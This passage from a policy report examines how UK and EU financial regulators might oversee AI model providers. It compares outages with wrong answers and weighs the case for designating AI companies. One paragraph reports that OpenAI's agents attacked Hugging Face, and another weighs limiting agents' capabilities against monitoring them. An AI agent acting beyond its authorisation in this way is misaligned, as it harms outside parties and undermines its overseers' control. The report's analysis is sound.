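| Through a designated cloud company | The cloud company, for services the Treasury or regulators consider material |
| Inside a vendor's software | Usually only the cloud underneath |
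| An open-weight model on the bank's own machines | Nobody |

A bank that contracts directly with Anthropic could bring part of the arrangement under oversight by using the same model through Amazon's cloud instead, but Anthropic could still withdraw the model. A well-run cloud could not have helped when Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5, though the supply-chain rules might have pushed the cloud company to plan for such a loss.

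Google also makes models, but the designated company is Google Cloud EMEA Limited, a regional sales and service company. The oversight covers the resilience of what that company provides to UK firms, not how Google trains its models.

### Why outages fit the rules better than wrong answers

Both European regimes grew out of worries about cloud computing, where the main danger is that a service stops. An outage has a start, an end and a list of affected customers. The provider can usually detect it before the banks do, and a regulator can set a recovery target that means the same thing for every customer.

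Wrong answers have none of these features. Provider A doesn't know the example bank's repayment charges, so it can't tell when its model misstates one. The same answer may be right for another bank. Even a regulator with full access to provider A would need each bank's documents to count the errors.

Suppose twenty banks use provider A for chat, and each receives 100,000 mortgage questions spread evenly over a month (illustrative figures). An outage of 14.5 hours, as long as the one at Amazon in October 2025, would leave about 40,000 questions unanswered. If instead an update raised the share of wrong answers from 2% to 5% for the whole month, customers would receive 60,000 more wrong answers than usual, without any downtime. The outage would bring incident reports, headlines and perhaps a parliamentary inquiry, while the update might bring a few hundred complaints, which the twenty banks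 would handle separately. Customers who get no answer generally know it and ask again, unlike those who get a wrong one.

Shelby traces the problem to two bodies of rules that developed separately. The EU's AI Act and similar standards cover whether a system is safe, fair and accurate, while resilience rules cover whether a service survives a failure. Different teams in a bank usually handle each, and they rarely share a register. Shelby is mainly concerned about a trustworthy model with no backup, but customers worry more about a provider with excellent data centres and a model that gives bad advice.

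Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed some duties on makers of general-purpose models for what their models do. An office of the European Commission enforces these duties, rather than the financial authorities. According to Shelby, a provisional deal in May 2026 postponed most of the Act's strictest rules, which cover uses such as credit scoring, to December 2027.

In the UK, financial regulators deal with wrong answers from AI through the banks. Geale told the MPs that the FCA's supervisors do not go into individual models, and doubted that they would spot a rogue piece of data. The supervisors look at results, including complaints and ombudsman cases, and hold a named senior manager responsible. This is a reasonable way to supervise one bank's chat assistant, but it works less well when one provider's update harms customers of twenty banks, because each bank is accountable for a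 fault it did not cause and may not be able to trace.

The UK regime's rules on changes to systems come closest to closing this gap. If regulators treated a new model version as a system change, a designated provider might have to test it and warn its customers first. These steps would not prove the model right, but they would give each bank the chance to run its own 1,000 questions before the new version reached the bank's customers. That chance is most of what the example bank needed when provider A's update began misreading incomes.

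Unauthorised behaviour by AI systems is the risk these regimes fit worst. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI's services to banks kept running, so under a strict reading of a resilience regime there would be nothing to report. The broad British rule that providers must control their affairs responsibly comes closer to covering the attack, but the British regime covers services to financial firms, and a cybersecurity test inside an AI laboratory is not such a service.

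### Should AI companies be designated?

The Treasury Committee welcomed the first four designations. According to Lewis Silkin (2026), it still thinks the government may need to designate specific AI firms as financial firms use more AI, and should watch closely so that the UK is not vulnerable if a major provider fails. This is softer than the January report, which called for the major AI providers to be designated by the end of 2026.

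The government expects further designations, but Blake's letter says that only a small number of companies will ever qualify.

The providers disagreed about whether they would be designated. Radmore's *AI providers respond to Treasury Committee* summarises their replies to the MPs. The biggest expected designation and supported the regime, but warned against duplicating existing oversight. Some smaller companies, and some that don't see finance as their focus, did not expect it. Meta said it had no specific strategy for financial services, although a fifth of the traditional institutions in the Cambridge survey use its models, so a company's own view of its market is a poor guide to how much banks depend on it.

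Several providers pointed to data centres spread over different regions as evidence of resilience, which is no protection against the withdrawal of a model.

The best reason to designate is that banks cannot do the job themselves. A single bank sees only its own dependence, has little bargaining power, and gains only part of the benefit when a provider becomes safer. A regulator sees the whole market and can ask for test results that no customer would get. Direct oversight could also do something capital cannot, which is to make the failure itself rarer. If a ten-day outage at provider A costs twenty banks €10bn and happens once in 50 years, it costs them €200m a year on average. Halving its frequency would save €100m a year without any bank holding more capital. (The figures are illustrative, and nobody could show that oversight had halved anything so rare.)

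Losses in the worst years would fall more slowly. If the outage comes once in 100 years, each bank's average loss in the worst 1% of years is still €500m, because the outage happens in exactly those years. That figure falls only if the outage becomes rarer, reaching €250m at once in 200 years. Nagaraj and Lee, who would limit shared dependence on any one model, also argue that defences which rely on detecting attacks have to keep improving as attackers do, whereas removing a dangerous capability works against any attacker. Applied to a provider, this suggests that regulators should care more about what its agents can do than about how closely it watches them.

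The main argument against designating now is that the legal test may not be met. The FPC found in April 2026 that advanced AI did not yet pose a systemic risk, which is hard to reconcile with a finding that one AI company's failure could threaten the system. The market could also change during the roughly six months a designation takes, since the Cambridge researchers expected their ranking of model providers to change within months. Banks might also treat designation as an endorsement, whatever the minister says, and move more work to designated companies.

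Supervisors' expertise is another constraint. Mutton told the MPs that the Bank would not train every supervisor to examine an AI model. He wanted enough specialists to question the framework around it and the main choices its makers had made. Overseeing a model company would require more of these specialists, and the AI companies are hiring from the same pool.

Designation would also do little about restrictions imposed by foreign governments. In a report of 7 July, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee cited the US limits on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as evidence that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technology, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. A British regulator can require a company to plan for disruption, but the company will still comply if the US government orders it to shut off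 foreign users.

The evidence for designating a particular AI company today looks thin, but the case for preparing looks strong, because the first four designations took eighteen months and the FPC thinks the risk could grow quickly. Meanwhile, regulators could find out which banks run important services on which models, including models inside other vendors' software. They could also add model access to the material services of the cloud companies they already oversee, which would need no new designation.

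### Autumn 2026

Scrutiny became more urgent in the autumn, though most of it fell on banks rather than their suppliers. On 30 September Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, said in a speech that AI was testing regulators' ability to monitor risks that build up across many institutions at once. According to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026), nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks were using generative AI. Lagarde said that most uses still involved limited autonomy, but that agents were beginning to take on more discretion, for example in trading strategies. She also warned that firms with similar AI models could react in the same way.

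Two weeks later Anand and colleagues reported that three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, had expanded the questions they put to banks earlier in the year to cover the use of Chinese-developed technology and of AI agents in cyber defences. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank feared that AI could seriously disrupt markets sooner than they had thought, and were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. On the same day the International Monetary Fund warned against "complacency" in financial markets.

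The Chinese financial news site 中财网 reports in *监管加紧围堵AI自主代理风险 银行金融稳定承压* (2026) that American regulators returned to questions about limits, shutdown and outside suppliers, and also asked whether banks could audit how a system reached a decision. The regulators were still mainly gathering information and had issued no new binding rules.

They were firmer about backups, which they wanted completely independent of a bank's main systems. The example bank's backup for customer chat would not meet that standard if the vendor's software runs on the same cloud as provider A.
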